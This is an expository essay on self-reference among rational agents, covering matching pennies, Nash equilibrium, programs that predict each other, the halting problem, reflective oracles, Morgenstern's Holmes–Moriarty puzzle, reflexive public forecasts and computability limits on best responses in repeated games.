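# Self-reference between rational agents: reflective oracles, Löbian cooperation and academic game theory

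## What goes wrong when players try to predict one another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A goalkeeper facing a penalty does best to dive towards the ball, and the kicker does best to shoot away from the dive, so each wants to predict the other. To predict the kicker, the goalkeeper has to predict what the kicker expects the goalkeeper to do. That depends in turn on what the kicker thinks the goalkeeper has predicted, so the goalkeeper's prediction ends up referring to itself.

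Players can often predict one another without any trouble. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both walk to the station clock because each expects the other to go there, and both are right. In other cases, the self-reference makes a plain description of perfectly rational players contradictory. Economists ran into this problem in the 1920s, before game theory existed, and since about 2010 a group of researchers worried about artificial intelligence has also worked on it. One of the smallest textbook games shows the problem.

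### Matching pennies

In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, the players are Even and Odd. Each secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then both show their coins. If the coins match, Even wins a dollar from Odd; if they differ, Odd wins a dollar from Even. Each cell of the table lists Even's payoff first.

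| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even plays heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even plays tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. Even's best response to heads is heads, and Odd's best response to heads is tails. In every cell of the table, one of the two players would do better by switching. From heads–heads, Odd would switch to tails, then Even would switch to tails, then Odd would switch back to heads, and then Even would too, which returns them to heads–heads.

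The circling stops if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability q. Even then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so Even prefers heads when q is above one half, prefers tails when q is below it, and has no preference when q is exactly one half. If q is above one half, Even plays heads for certain, but Odd's best response to that is tails for certain, which contradicts q being above one half. A q below one half fails in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to Even's probability of heads. The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other only when both players choose heads with probability one half, and each player then wins nothing on average.

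Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the rest. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. In his terms, one list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first list does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. The definition is therefore self-referential, and Nash dealt with this by looking for a fixed point, a list that belongs to its own set of best responses. He proved that one exists using a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani, which requires that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and that best responses remain best responses in the limit. In matching pennies, Even's best response jumps from tails to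 heads as q passes one half, and an equilibrium exists only because every mixture of the two is a best response when q is exactly one half.

The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* informally defines a Nash equilibrium as a situation in which each player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. It is hard to say what kind of agent could meet both conditions by its own reasoning, even though neither seems demanding for a perfectly rational player.

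### Two programs that read each other

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) pose the question by modelling each player as a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or carrying one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The machine makes no random choices, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* lists as the determinacy condition. Because the tape is endless and there is no deadline, a Turing machine never fails to compute something for lack of memory or time.

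Turing also showed how to write any such machine down as a number, and how to build a universal machine that reads the number and behaves like the machine it describes. One program can therefore run another from its source code. In a game, a player also needs its own code, because its opponent is reacting to it. Odd's move depends on what Odd finds when it reads Even's code, so Even needs that code too in order to work out what Odd will do.

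A program can have access to its own code. This is the informal version of Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem that Keller (2010) gave his students in *The Recursion Theorem*. The program stores a template, which is a text with a gap in it, and an instruction to fill the gap with that same text. The filled-in result is the whole program. Storing a complete copy wouldn't work, because a program that contained one along with anything else would be longer than itself. Programmers call the template technique quining, and Fallenstein and colleagues point out that it also allows two programs to have each other's code.

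Let Even and Odd be two deterministic programs of this kind, each with the rules of the game, both source codes and unlimited computing power. Suppose each correctly predicts the other's action and plays a best response. Even plays either heads or tails with certainty.

If Even plays heads, Odd predicts this and plays the best response, tails. Even predicts tails and plays the best response to it, which is also tails, contradicting the assumption that Even plays heads. If Even plays tails, Odd predicts this and plays heads, so Even predicts heads and plays heads, which is again a contradiction. A deterministic program must play either heads or tails, so the two programs cannot both predict each other correctly and play best responses.

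The argument still allows one of the two programs to succeed. If Even's code only prints "heads", Odd can read the code, play tails and win every time. But the programs cannot *both* predict correctly and *both* respond optimally, because their two actions would then form a Nash equilibrium without any randomness, and the table has no such equilibrium. If both players instead won a dollar when the coins matched, two programs that expect heads and play heads would both predict correctly and respond optimally.

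The programs still need a way to predict each other in that friendlier game, and the obvious method, in which each program runs the other's code, fails. Even begins by simulating Odd. The simulated Odd begins by simulating Even, this second Even begins by simulating Odd, and so on. No simulation ever returns an answer, so neither program halts and neither penny is turned. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, pointed out in 1987 that a machine cannot perfectly predict its opponents while also taking part in the game.

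Capping the length of the simulation would end the loop, but if Even gives up after a million steps and plays some default action, Even has not predicted Odd. If Odd's cap is high enough, Odd can simulate Even past that point, see the default action and respond to it, so once again only one player predicts the other.

### The diagonal argument

A program that studies its opponent's code without running it still can't predict what every opponent will do, because no program can solve the halting problem. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that some program H always gives the right answer. We could then use H to build a second program, D, which takes a program's code as input and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own code. D then does the opposite: it runs for ever if H's output is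 yes and halts if the output is no. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers. If the numbers in any list of real numbers are written as rows of digits, changing the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal produces a number that differs from every row. In the halting proof, the rows are programs, the columns are the codes they take as inputs, and D is the altered diagonal.

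More generally, if a device is meant to predict every program in some class, and those programs can consult it, one of them can request a prediction of its own behavior and then do the opposite. The recursion theorem provides the self-description the program needs to do this. The device will either predict that program's behavior wrongly or give no prediction.

D is contrived to make a point, but the payoffs in matching pennies reward an ordinary player for behaving the same way. Even plays whatever it predicts Odd will play, and Odd wins a dollar by playing the opposite of what Even plays, so Odd defeats every prediction of itself just by trying to win the dollar.

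A program can avoid contradiction by looping forever instead of answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* considers a program d that takes the code of any program, simulates that program on its own code and adds one to the result. Given its own code, d would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns. Yet d can exist without contradiction, because on that input it simulates itself simulating itself and never returns anything. A universal machine can likewise predict programs without ever giving a false answer, but only because it sometimes gives no answer. A predictor that always answers will be wrong about some contrarian program.

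The same construction that yields a contradiction in the halting proof yields a fixed point in the recursion theorem. By this theorem, any computable way of rewriting programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logician Robert Soare's description of the theorem as "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails".

### Stronger machines and random ones

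If Turing machines cannot predict one another, more powerful machines might. In 1939 Turing introduced machines that consult an oracle, an imagined device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. Logicians use oracles to compare the difficulty of problems, by asking what else a machine could compute if it had the answers to some unsolvable problem. A halting oracle answers whether a given Turing machine halts.

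With a halting oracle, Even can predict any ordinary program. It asks the oracle whether Odd will halt, and if the answer is yes, it runs Odd to the end to see which action Odd takes. But if Odd has the same oracle, Odd is no longer an ordinary Turing machine, and the oracle covers only ordinary Turing machines. The halting proof also applies to programs that consult the oracle, so no such program can decide whether every other such program halts. A stronger oracle could decide this, but two players who share the stronger oracle would face the same problem. Each stronger oracle lets a player predict players with weaker oracles, but the game that matters for a theory of rational play is the one between equals.

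To predict one another, players would need an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The diagonal argument rules this out if every answer is a fixed yes or no. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues invented, avoid the problem by answering some questions at random.

Classical game theory also uses randomness to avoid the contradiction. If Odd tosses a fair coin, Even can correctly predict "heads with probability one half", and any action is then an optimal response. But giving each program a coin is not enough. Even still has to find out Odd's probabilities, and a coin-tossing Even that simulates a coin-tossing Odd can fall into the same endless loop. Since Even's actions are equally good, Even also has no reason to play heads exactly half the time, though Odd could exploit any other probability. Fallenstein and colleagues further object that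 the classical theory starts from an explicit list of players and treats them as special objects, whereas real players are physical things made of the same stuff as rocks and clouds. They wanted a theory in which an agent encounters its opponents as ordinary parts of its environment.

### Three forms of the problem

The puzzle of the two programs, which concerns predicting actions, also has a version for players who start out ignorant and learn over many rounds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how each player has to keep and update beliefs about the opponents' strategies, which presumably depend on the opponents' reasoning about that player. For this to work, the strategies a player considers possible must include the ones the opponents actually use, but the opponents are choosing theirs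 by the same method.

**Beliefs about beliefs** raise a difficulty without any computation. Even has a belief about Odd's penny, a belief about what Odd believes about Even's penny, a belief about what Odd believes that Even believes, and so on without end. We can ask whether one mathematical model can hold the whole series, and whether it can hold every belief that the players can describe. The second question brings back the diagonal argument.

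Finally, a player may **condition its action on the other's code**. If two copies of a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program cooperates" play each other, they follow the rule whether both cooperate or both refuse. So there are two consistent outcomes, whereas two deterministic programs playing matching pennies have none. The rule does not determine which outcome occurs, and simulation cannot determine it either, because it never ends.

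### Two groups of researchers

Most work on these problems belongs to academic game theory, a branch of economics and mathematics. In the interview *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, Tamer Başar traces the field's start to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. He counts ten Nobel laureates in economics honoured mainly for game theory between 1994 and 2012, including Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 prize.

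The safety community is much smaller and younger. Its members study idealised agents because they worry about what very capable AI systems might do, and many have had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, or to the web forum LessWrong. Fallenstein and Taylor worked at MIRI when they wrote *Reflective Oracles* with Christiano, who was at the University of California, Berkeley, and MIRI supported the research. In 2015 the three still placed machines of human-level intelligence and above "firmly in the domain of futurism". They said the aim of this kind of foundational work was to make sure that such machines would behave as intended if anyone built them. Their dislike of special players fits that aim, since an AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on.

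The groups sometimes work on the same problems. Wyeth and colleagues, among them Taylor and Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic, took up a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had posed in 1993. Their paper includes a short glossary for readers from either group, which lists the machine-learning term "stochastic policy" as equivalent to the game-theory term "mixed strategy".

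## How did economists meet the problem before game theory existed?

In the 1920s, several economists were trying to build time into the idea of equilibrium. In the simplest version, a market is in equilibrium when buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell at the going price. But a farmer who sows wheat in October cares about the price next August. That price depends on how much wheat other farmers sow, which depends on the price they expect. Between 1927 and 1929, Gunnar Myrdal, Friedrich Hayek and Erik Lindahl each described an equilibrium over time, in which everyone's plans for the future fit together. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), an essay on the blog Uneasy Money, explains that such plans fit together only if people correctly foresee the prices they are planning around. The theory therefore seemed to require perfect foresight.

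### Morgenstern's objection

Oskar Morgenstern attacked that assumption in his 1928 book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, and again in a 1935 article, "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium". By then he was running the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research, having succeeded Hayek in 1931, according to Uneasy Money.

Both times he used an example from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes is fleeing London for the Continent by way of Dover. As his train leaves Victoria Station, he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop before Dover is Canterbury. If Holmes means to go to Dover, Moriarty will foresee this and go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee that as well, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without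 end. *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (Koppl and Rosser, 2002), a *Metroeconomica* article on the problem, takes its title from a remark Moriarty makes to Holmes earlier in the story.

Morgenstern thought that adding more people only made matters worse, and that the result was always "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". He complained that equilibrium theory made "impossibly high claims" for the intellect of ordinary buyers and sellers. His more serious complaint was that the theory was incoherent, because he took it to rest on perfect foresight by everybody, which he held to be incoherent.

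The example shows a real contradiction, but Morgenstern concluded too much from it. Holmes and Moriarty want opposite things, so whichever man can be predicted loses. A wheat farmer usually loses nothing when a neighbour guesses how much he will sow. The two friends who each head for the station clock can also reason endlessly about each other's thoughts, but this is harmless because every step leads them to the clock. Morgenstern would have needed a separate argument to show that markets are more like the chase than the friends' meeting.

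### Hayek's compatible plans

In 1937 Hayek published what looks like a reply, *Economics and Knowledge*. It described equilibrium as a state in which people's plans are compatible, meaning that each person's plan relies on other people doing what they actually intend to do. Suppose a miller plans to sell a baker a hundred sacks of flour in March, and the baker plans to buy a hundred sacks from the miller in March. Their plans are compatible, and each has correct foresight about the sale, but neither needs perfect foresight. The baker can be wrong about the price of tin, or not know why the miller chose to sell a hundred sacks, as long as this doesn't affect what the baker plans to do.

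On this account, correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium. Equilibrium does not require a superhuman talent for prediction, because people might reach compatible plans by habit, trial and error or luck. How they actually do so is an empirical question. Hayek argued that the empirical part of economic theory, the part concerned with causes and effects, consists of propositions about how people acquire knowledge.

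This is a good answer to the complaint about impossibly high claims, but it doesn't help Holmes. The chase is like matching pennies, because whichever stations the two men plan on, one of them is wrong about the other. Hayek's definition is consistent, but no pair of plans in the chase satisfies it as long as each plan has to name a station.

### Solving the Holmes game

In 1928, the year of Morgenstern's first book, John von Neumann published the mathematics needed to analyse the example. His minimax theorem proved that in a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, both players have an optimal strategy if they may randomise. Émile Borel had already solved some small games of this kind in 1921, and particular cases go back to the early eighteenth century. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the theorem to the two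 trains.

*The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (Carter, 1988), a short paper on their treatment of the story, lists the numbers they chose. Each cell gives Moriarty's payoff, which Holmes wants to minimize.

| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes at either station. He gets 0 if he goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off early, because Holmes is safe for the moment but still in England. He gets −50, his worst result, if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes to the Continent.

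Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. If Holmes also goes to Dover, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 100(1 − p). Raising p increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so Moriarty maximizes his guaranteed expected payoff by making the two equal. Setting 150p − 50 = 100(1 − p) gives p = 0.6 and an expected payoff of 40 whatever Holmes does.

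Now suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability q. Moriarty's expected payoff is 100q if he goes to Dover and 100(1 − q) − 50q, or 100 − 150q, if he goes to Canterbury. Holmes wants to keep the larger of these as low as he can, so he also makes them equal, which gives q = 0.4. Moriarty then expects 40 at either station. Since Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40 and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more, 40 is the value of the game.

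Moriarty catches Holmes at Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so Holmes dies with probability 0.48. He reaches the Continent with probability 0.16. With probability 0.36 he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover.

That last outcome is what happens in the story. Holmes and Watson get out at Canterbury and watch the special train go past, and Holmes remarks, "There are limits, you see, to our friend's intelligence" (quoted in Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot*, 2018). Conan Doyle avoided the contradiction by letting Holmes predict Moriarty but not the other way round.

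Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes's complete victory is somewhat misleading, because the odds favour Moriarty and Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria. Carter found the footnote extraordinary, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and he took it as evidence that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not fully absorbed their own theory. That seems a little harsh, since the footnote reads like a joke and 48% is the right probability for a bystander at Victoria who doesn't know which station either man will choose. Carter's defence of Conan Doyle is stronger, because the theory allows all four combinations of stations, and with these payoffs the one in the story is the most likely.

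The footnote also cites a suggestion from Morgenstern's 1928 book that the journey was unnecessary because the loser could be determined before it began. If both men randomise, nobody can name the loser before the train leaves Victoria. Carter advises Holmes "to insist on the game being played out".

### What randomising settles and what it leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern advised Holmes to choose at random, going to Dover with probability 0.4 and getting off at Canterbury otherwise. Moriarty can know this probability, and Holmes can know that he knows, yet neither gains by changing his strategy, however many steps ahead he reasons. If the advice had simply been to get off at Canterbury, Moriarty could have read it and waited there. Morgenstern's puzzle therefore has a consistent solution that every player can know, as long as foresight means knowing the other man's probabilities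 and not where he will get off.

The exact probabilities matter. If Holmes tosses a fair coin instead, Moriarty averages 50 by going to Dover and 25 by going to Canterbury. If Moriarty knows about the coin, he will go to Dover and raise his average from 40 to 50.

But Moriarty is then in the same position as Even facing a fair coin. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty's expected payoff is 40 at either station, so the calculation gives him no reason to go to Dover with probability 0.6 rather than any other.

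One reason to use the equilibrium probabilities is caution. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, he gets 40 on average even if Holmes has found out his probabilities, whereas if he always went to Dover he could get nothing. This is sensible for a player who fears being outguessed. But Morgenstern had asked about perfectly rational players with correct predictions, and a player who has correctly predicted that Holmes will use 0.4 has nothing to fear. Caution is also of limited use outside games of pure conflict, because in other games the equilibrium probabilities may make the opponent indifferent without protecting the player who uses them.

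### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster who speaks in public faces a similar regress. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described prophecies that bring about their own fulfilment, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails. Other prophecies defeat themselves, because people react to them in ways that make them wrong. A forecaster may try to allow for this reaction, but people react to the corrected forecast too, which makes it wrong as well. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later recalled, in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, that this regress had led people to believe that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

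Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, set out to show that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls in the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises Grunberg and Modigliani's argument. Let P be the price that a forecaster announces and p the price that results. People react to the announcement, so p = R(P), where R is the reaction function. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of R, a number P* for which R(P*) = P*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is closely related to the theorem Nash had used for games, guarantees that such a number exists if R is continuous and bounded.

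A potato market with invented numbers shows how this works. Growers harvest 100 sacks for every dollar of the price they expect, and the price at which buyers will take the whole harvest is 12 dollars minus one dollar for every 200 sacks. Last year's price was 12 dollars. If nobody publishes a forecast, the growers expect 12 dollars again and harvest 1,200 sacks, and the price falls to 6 dollars. An economist who keeps the forecast private can correctly predict this price.

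If she announces 6 and the growers believe her, they harvest only 600 sacks, and the price is 9. If she allows for this and announces 9, the price is 7.50, and if she announces 7.50, it is 8.25. Each of these forecasts is wrong because the growers respond to it. But the reaction function here is R(P) = 12 − P/2, and R(8) = 8, so if she announces 8, the growers harvest 800 sacks and the price is 8.

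In this market, each correction brings her closer to 8, but a correct forecast can exist even when the corrections never settle. Suppose the price is instead 24 dollars minus one dollar for every 50 sacks, and never falls below zero. If she announces 6, the price will be 12. Announcing 12 leads to a price of 0, and announcing 0 leads to a price of 24, after which her corrections alternate between 0 and 24 forever. Yet if she announced 8, the price would be 8. The regress therefore shows only that this method of looking for a correct forecast can fail.

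The proof is short when there is only one price. Suppose every forecast and every resulting price lies between 0 and 24. A forecast of 0 is then either exactly right or too low, and a forecast of 24 is either exactly right or too high. If neither is exactly right, and the resulting price changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 24, some forecast in between must be exactly right. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to many prices at once.

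The proof fails if the reaction to a forecast jumps. Suppose some of the Red party's supporters stay at home whenever a poll forecasts more than half the vote for Red. If Red then gets 45%, but gets 55% after any other forecast, no published forecast can be right. Real voters presumably react at different points, which smooths out the jump in a large electorate, although one critic of Simon objected that he had no right to use continuous quantities at all. A single person such as Holmes has only two stations to choose from. If he always does the opposite of what is publicly forecast, no forecast of his station can be right, but a forecast of his *probability* of going to Dover can be.

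Even when a correct forecast exists, Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function to find it, including how far people will believe her. If the growers in the first potato market give equal weight to her announcement and to last year's price of 12 dollars, then announcing 8 leads to a price of 7, and the correct forecast is 7.20. The forecaster needs to know less in Palacio-Vera's model, where people learn from their forecasting errors. In that model, if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her.

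In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held, in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

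Grunberg and Modigliani also assumed a single forecaster, who stands outside the market and has no reason to fool anyone. The growers don't need to predict her announcement or how other growers will interpret it. Holmes and Moriarty, by contrast, must each make their own forecast while trying to make the other's fail.

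## Can a perfectly rational player be a Turing machine?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which probabilities Holmes and Moriarty should use but didn't explain how either man would reason his way to them. By the 1980s this gap had become a problem. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) remarked that it was easy to name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games with several stages, each with a serious claim to be the right one.

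Binmore distinguished two ways of reaching an equilibrium. In an *eductive* process, the players reason carefully about the game and about each other. In an *evolutive* process, they adjust over many rounds, as commuters do when they drift away from crowded roads. Unlike commuters, eductive players need a theory of each other's thinking, and Binmore (1988) models such players as computing machines in the second part of the paper.

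A dispute about backward induction shows why the details of a player's reasoning matter. In a game of alternating moves, backward induction works out the best last move, then the best second-last move, and so on back to the start. If a player makes a move that this calculation rules out, it doesn't help the opponent decide whether the player slipped once or reasons in some other way. Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players might then abandon their backward-induction strategies. When he later wrote *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he believed that most theorists had come to agree, although Robert Aumann had just published a formal defence of backward induction.

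In Binmore's model, the machines exchange code numbers before play, so each has a complete description of the other. Binmore argued that a perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict its opponent from this description. No machine can always do this while also playing the game, so he called perfect rationality "an unattainable ideal" in the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote.

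### Anderlini's theorem

*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) turned this into a theorem, proving that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) presents a proof that draws on Binmore and Anderlini. The reasoning is shortest in the game of matching pennies.

Each player is a program that receives the opponent's code and outputs an action. Some programs never halt, but every player must act, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action. In matching pennies, Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. Let both defaults be heads.

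1. Take any program for Odd and call it O.
2. Build a program E for Even. E reconstructs its own code by the template trick, gives that code to O, and runs O to see what it does against E.
3. E outputs whatever O outputs.
4. Let O and E play each other. If O plays heads, E plays heads, and if O plays tails, E plays tails. If O never halts, E never halts either, and both play the default, heads.

The coins match in every case, so O should have played the other side. The same argument applies to any O, so no program for Odd plays a best response to every program Even might use.

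Unlike Odd, Even has a program that always replies correctly. It runs the opponent's code in this way and copies the result, so it matches every program for Odd. If the two players' defaults were different sides of the coin, the same method would work for Odd and fail for Even. The players can't both have such a program, because matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomness.

It's strange that whether a player can be perfectly rational depends on the default action it is assigned if its program never halts. Rubinstein admits that the default is arbitrary, and he thinks the need for one suggests that the standard model of a game leaves out details essential to describing deliberation. He also shows that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, both players have programs that always reply correctly. When two such programs meet, both run forever, so the players take their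 default actions, which are best responses to each other.

The failure can also occur without a conflict of interests. In another of Rubinstein's examples, both players get their highest payoff, 3 each, by choosing the same action, but with unsuitable defaults the first player still has no perfect program. The opponent that defeats the first player sometimes accepts 2 instead of 3 just to make the first player's reply wrong. The problem also arises when opponents pursue their own payoffs, where a rational player's failure is harder to excuse. Anderlini extended his theorem to the case where all the machines are economically optimising, and in matching pennies E is only trying to win the dollar.

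### Restricting the opponents

A player who knows that its opponent is rational may be able to predict the opponent's move without simulating it. Rubinstein uses this game to show how much this knowledge helps.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

Column gets more from a than from b whatever Row does. If Row knows that Column is rational, Row can conclude that Column will play a without running Column's code, and Row's best response is then also a. If Column might be any program, Row has to find out which program it is.

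In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) showed that a restriction of this kind restores consistency. His players use algorithms that both of them know. They can act rationally if they play only a natural class of "solvable" games and face only opponents who use rational algorithms, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies can't be in this class if the algorithms are deterministic.

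Canning also found that rationality is possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but that each combination needs its own algorithm and no algorithm is rational on all of them. The version of matching pennies in which both players win a dollar if the coins match suggests why. An algorithm that plays heads is perfectly rational among programs that always play heads, but not among programs that always play tails, where the rational algorithm plays tails.

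### Finite automata

Economists were also studying much simpler machines called finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, an action for each state, and a rule for changing state based on the opponent's move. In the mid-1980s Abraham Neyman and Rubinstein used automata to model players with limited abilities in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A two-state automaton can play tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

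Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton. The past affects the opponent's future moves only through the opponent's current state. A player who knows the opponent's design can keep track of that state and needs only one optimal action for each state, so a best response never needs more states than the opponent has.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that there may be no automaton that can *find* that best response, although a Turing machine always can. They asked whether the difficulty disappears if the players are Turing machines too, and found that it gets worse. In a large class of repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play. The games are discounted, meaning that later payoffs count for less than earlier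 ones.

### An exam that no program can pass

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) proves a similar result for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. The proof relies on a sorting problem that Nachbar and Zame had already used.

Suppose we number all programs and run each one on its own number. Some halt with the output 0, some halt with another output, and the rest never halt. No program can label every number "zero" or "non-zero" and be right about all the programs that halt, even if either label is allowed for those that never halt. If such a labelling program existed, another program could look up its own label and contradict it with its output, as in the halting proof.

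A simplified version of Dargaj and Simonsen's strategy tests the player on this. In every second round of the prisoner's dilemma, the player's move counts as an answer about the next program on the list, with cooperation meaning "zero" and defection meaning "non-zero". The strategy doesn't have the correct answers either, so in each round it runs all the programs covered so far for a few more steps. It cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, then defects forever.

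The examiner's strategy is computable, because each round takes a finite number of steps. A player who never gave a wrong answer could defect in all the other rounds and average at least 3.5 points. Once the examiner discovers a mistake, the player gets at most 1 point per round. The best response is therefore to give only right answers, and to defect when asked about a program that never halts. But any program that plays this game answers every question, so one that made no mistakes would be a sorting program. Since no sorting program exists, every program eventually fails the exam.

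This failure differs in kind from the one in Anderlini's theorem. Anderlini's opponent depends on the program it is meant to defeat, and some other program, perhaps one that just prints "heads", would have replied correctly. The examiner is a single opponent against whom *every* program falls short, and it doesn't need to read anyone's code.

How much a program loses depends on how much weight it gives to later rounds. In a discounted game, a program can run the examiner's code against every possible sequence of moves for, say, the next thousand rounds and choose the best plan. This plan is almost optimal if later rounds are worth almost nothing, and looking further ahead brings it arbitrarily close to optimal. In discounted games, Nachbar and Zame's theorem therefore rules out only an exact best response. Players who care only about their long-run average score can do much worse. Fortnow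 and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a fast-running strategy in the prisoner's dilemma that has a best response, but no program can guarantee a long-run average within 0.99 points of that response's, even if mistakes during an initial grace period are ignored.

Repeated matching pennies, by contrast, is easy for a player who knows the opponent's program, as long as that program always halts and doesn't randomise. The player runs the program, finds the next move and wins the round. The opponent can't make later rounds worth more or less to the player, because the player can win a dollar whichever side the opponent shows. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, when payoffs are long-run averages, an opponent can use a strategy with no computable best response exactly when some of its actions leave the player with a lower best payoff than others.

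In those same games, the opponent can also use a strategy that has no best response, computable or not. The opponent withholds the reward until the player makes a certain move, and after that withholds it at regular intervals, less often the longer the player waited. Waiting one more round always improves the player's long-run average, but a player who waits forever never gets the reward. There is therefore no best time to move, so the lack of a best response doesn't always come from a limit on computation.

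### Does it follow that perfect rationality is impossible?

Binmore's conclusion follows if a perfectly rational player must be a program and must reply correctly to every other program. Letting players be something other than programs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a player could be any rule for choosing an action against each possible opponent. Rubinstein observes that no set of players could contain every such rule, because by Cantor's argument there would always be more rules than players.

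The demand for a correct reply to *every* program is easier to dispute. A player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma does best to defect whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't need to predict the opponent's move. Rubinstein also calls the assumption that players can read each other's algorithms very strong. When economists say that players in equilibrium know one another's behavior, they usually mean that the players have seen how others behave in a settled situation. Anderlini's theorem is therefore a problem for eductive accounts of equilibrium and has little bearing on evolutive ones, although Nachbar found a potential conflict between prediction and optimisation for learning players too.

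Some eductive accounts also don't require simulation. In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) consider rules that select a set of plausible actions for each player in a game and in every smaller game inside it. They require that all of a player's plausible actions be best responses to a single belief about the opponent, and that plausible actions remain plausible after the players discard the implausible ones. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, only one rule satisfies both conditions, and it selects exactly the actions played with positive probability in the Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, it correctly selects heads and tails for both players but doesn't specify that each should be played with probability one half.

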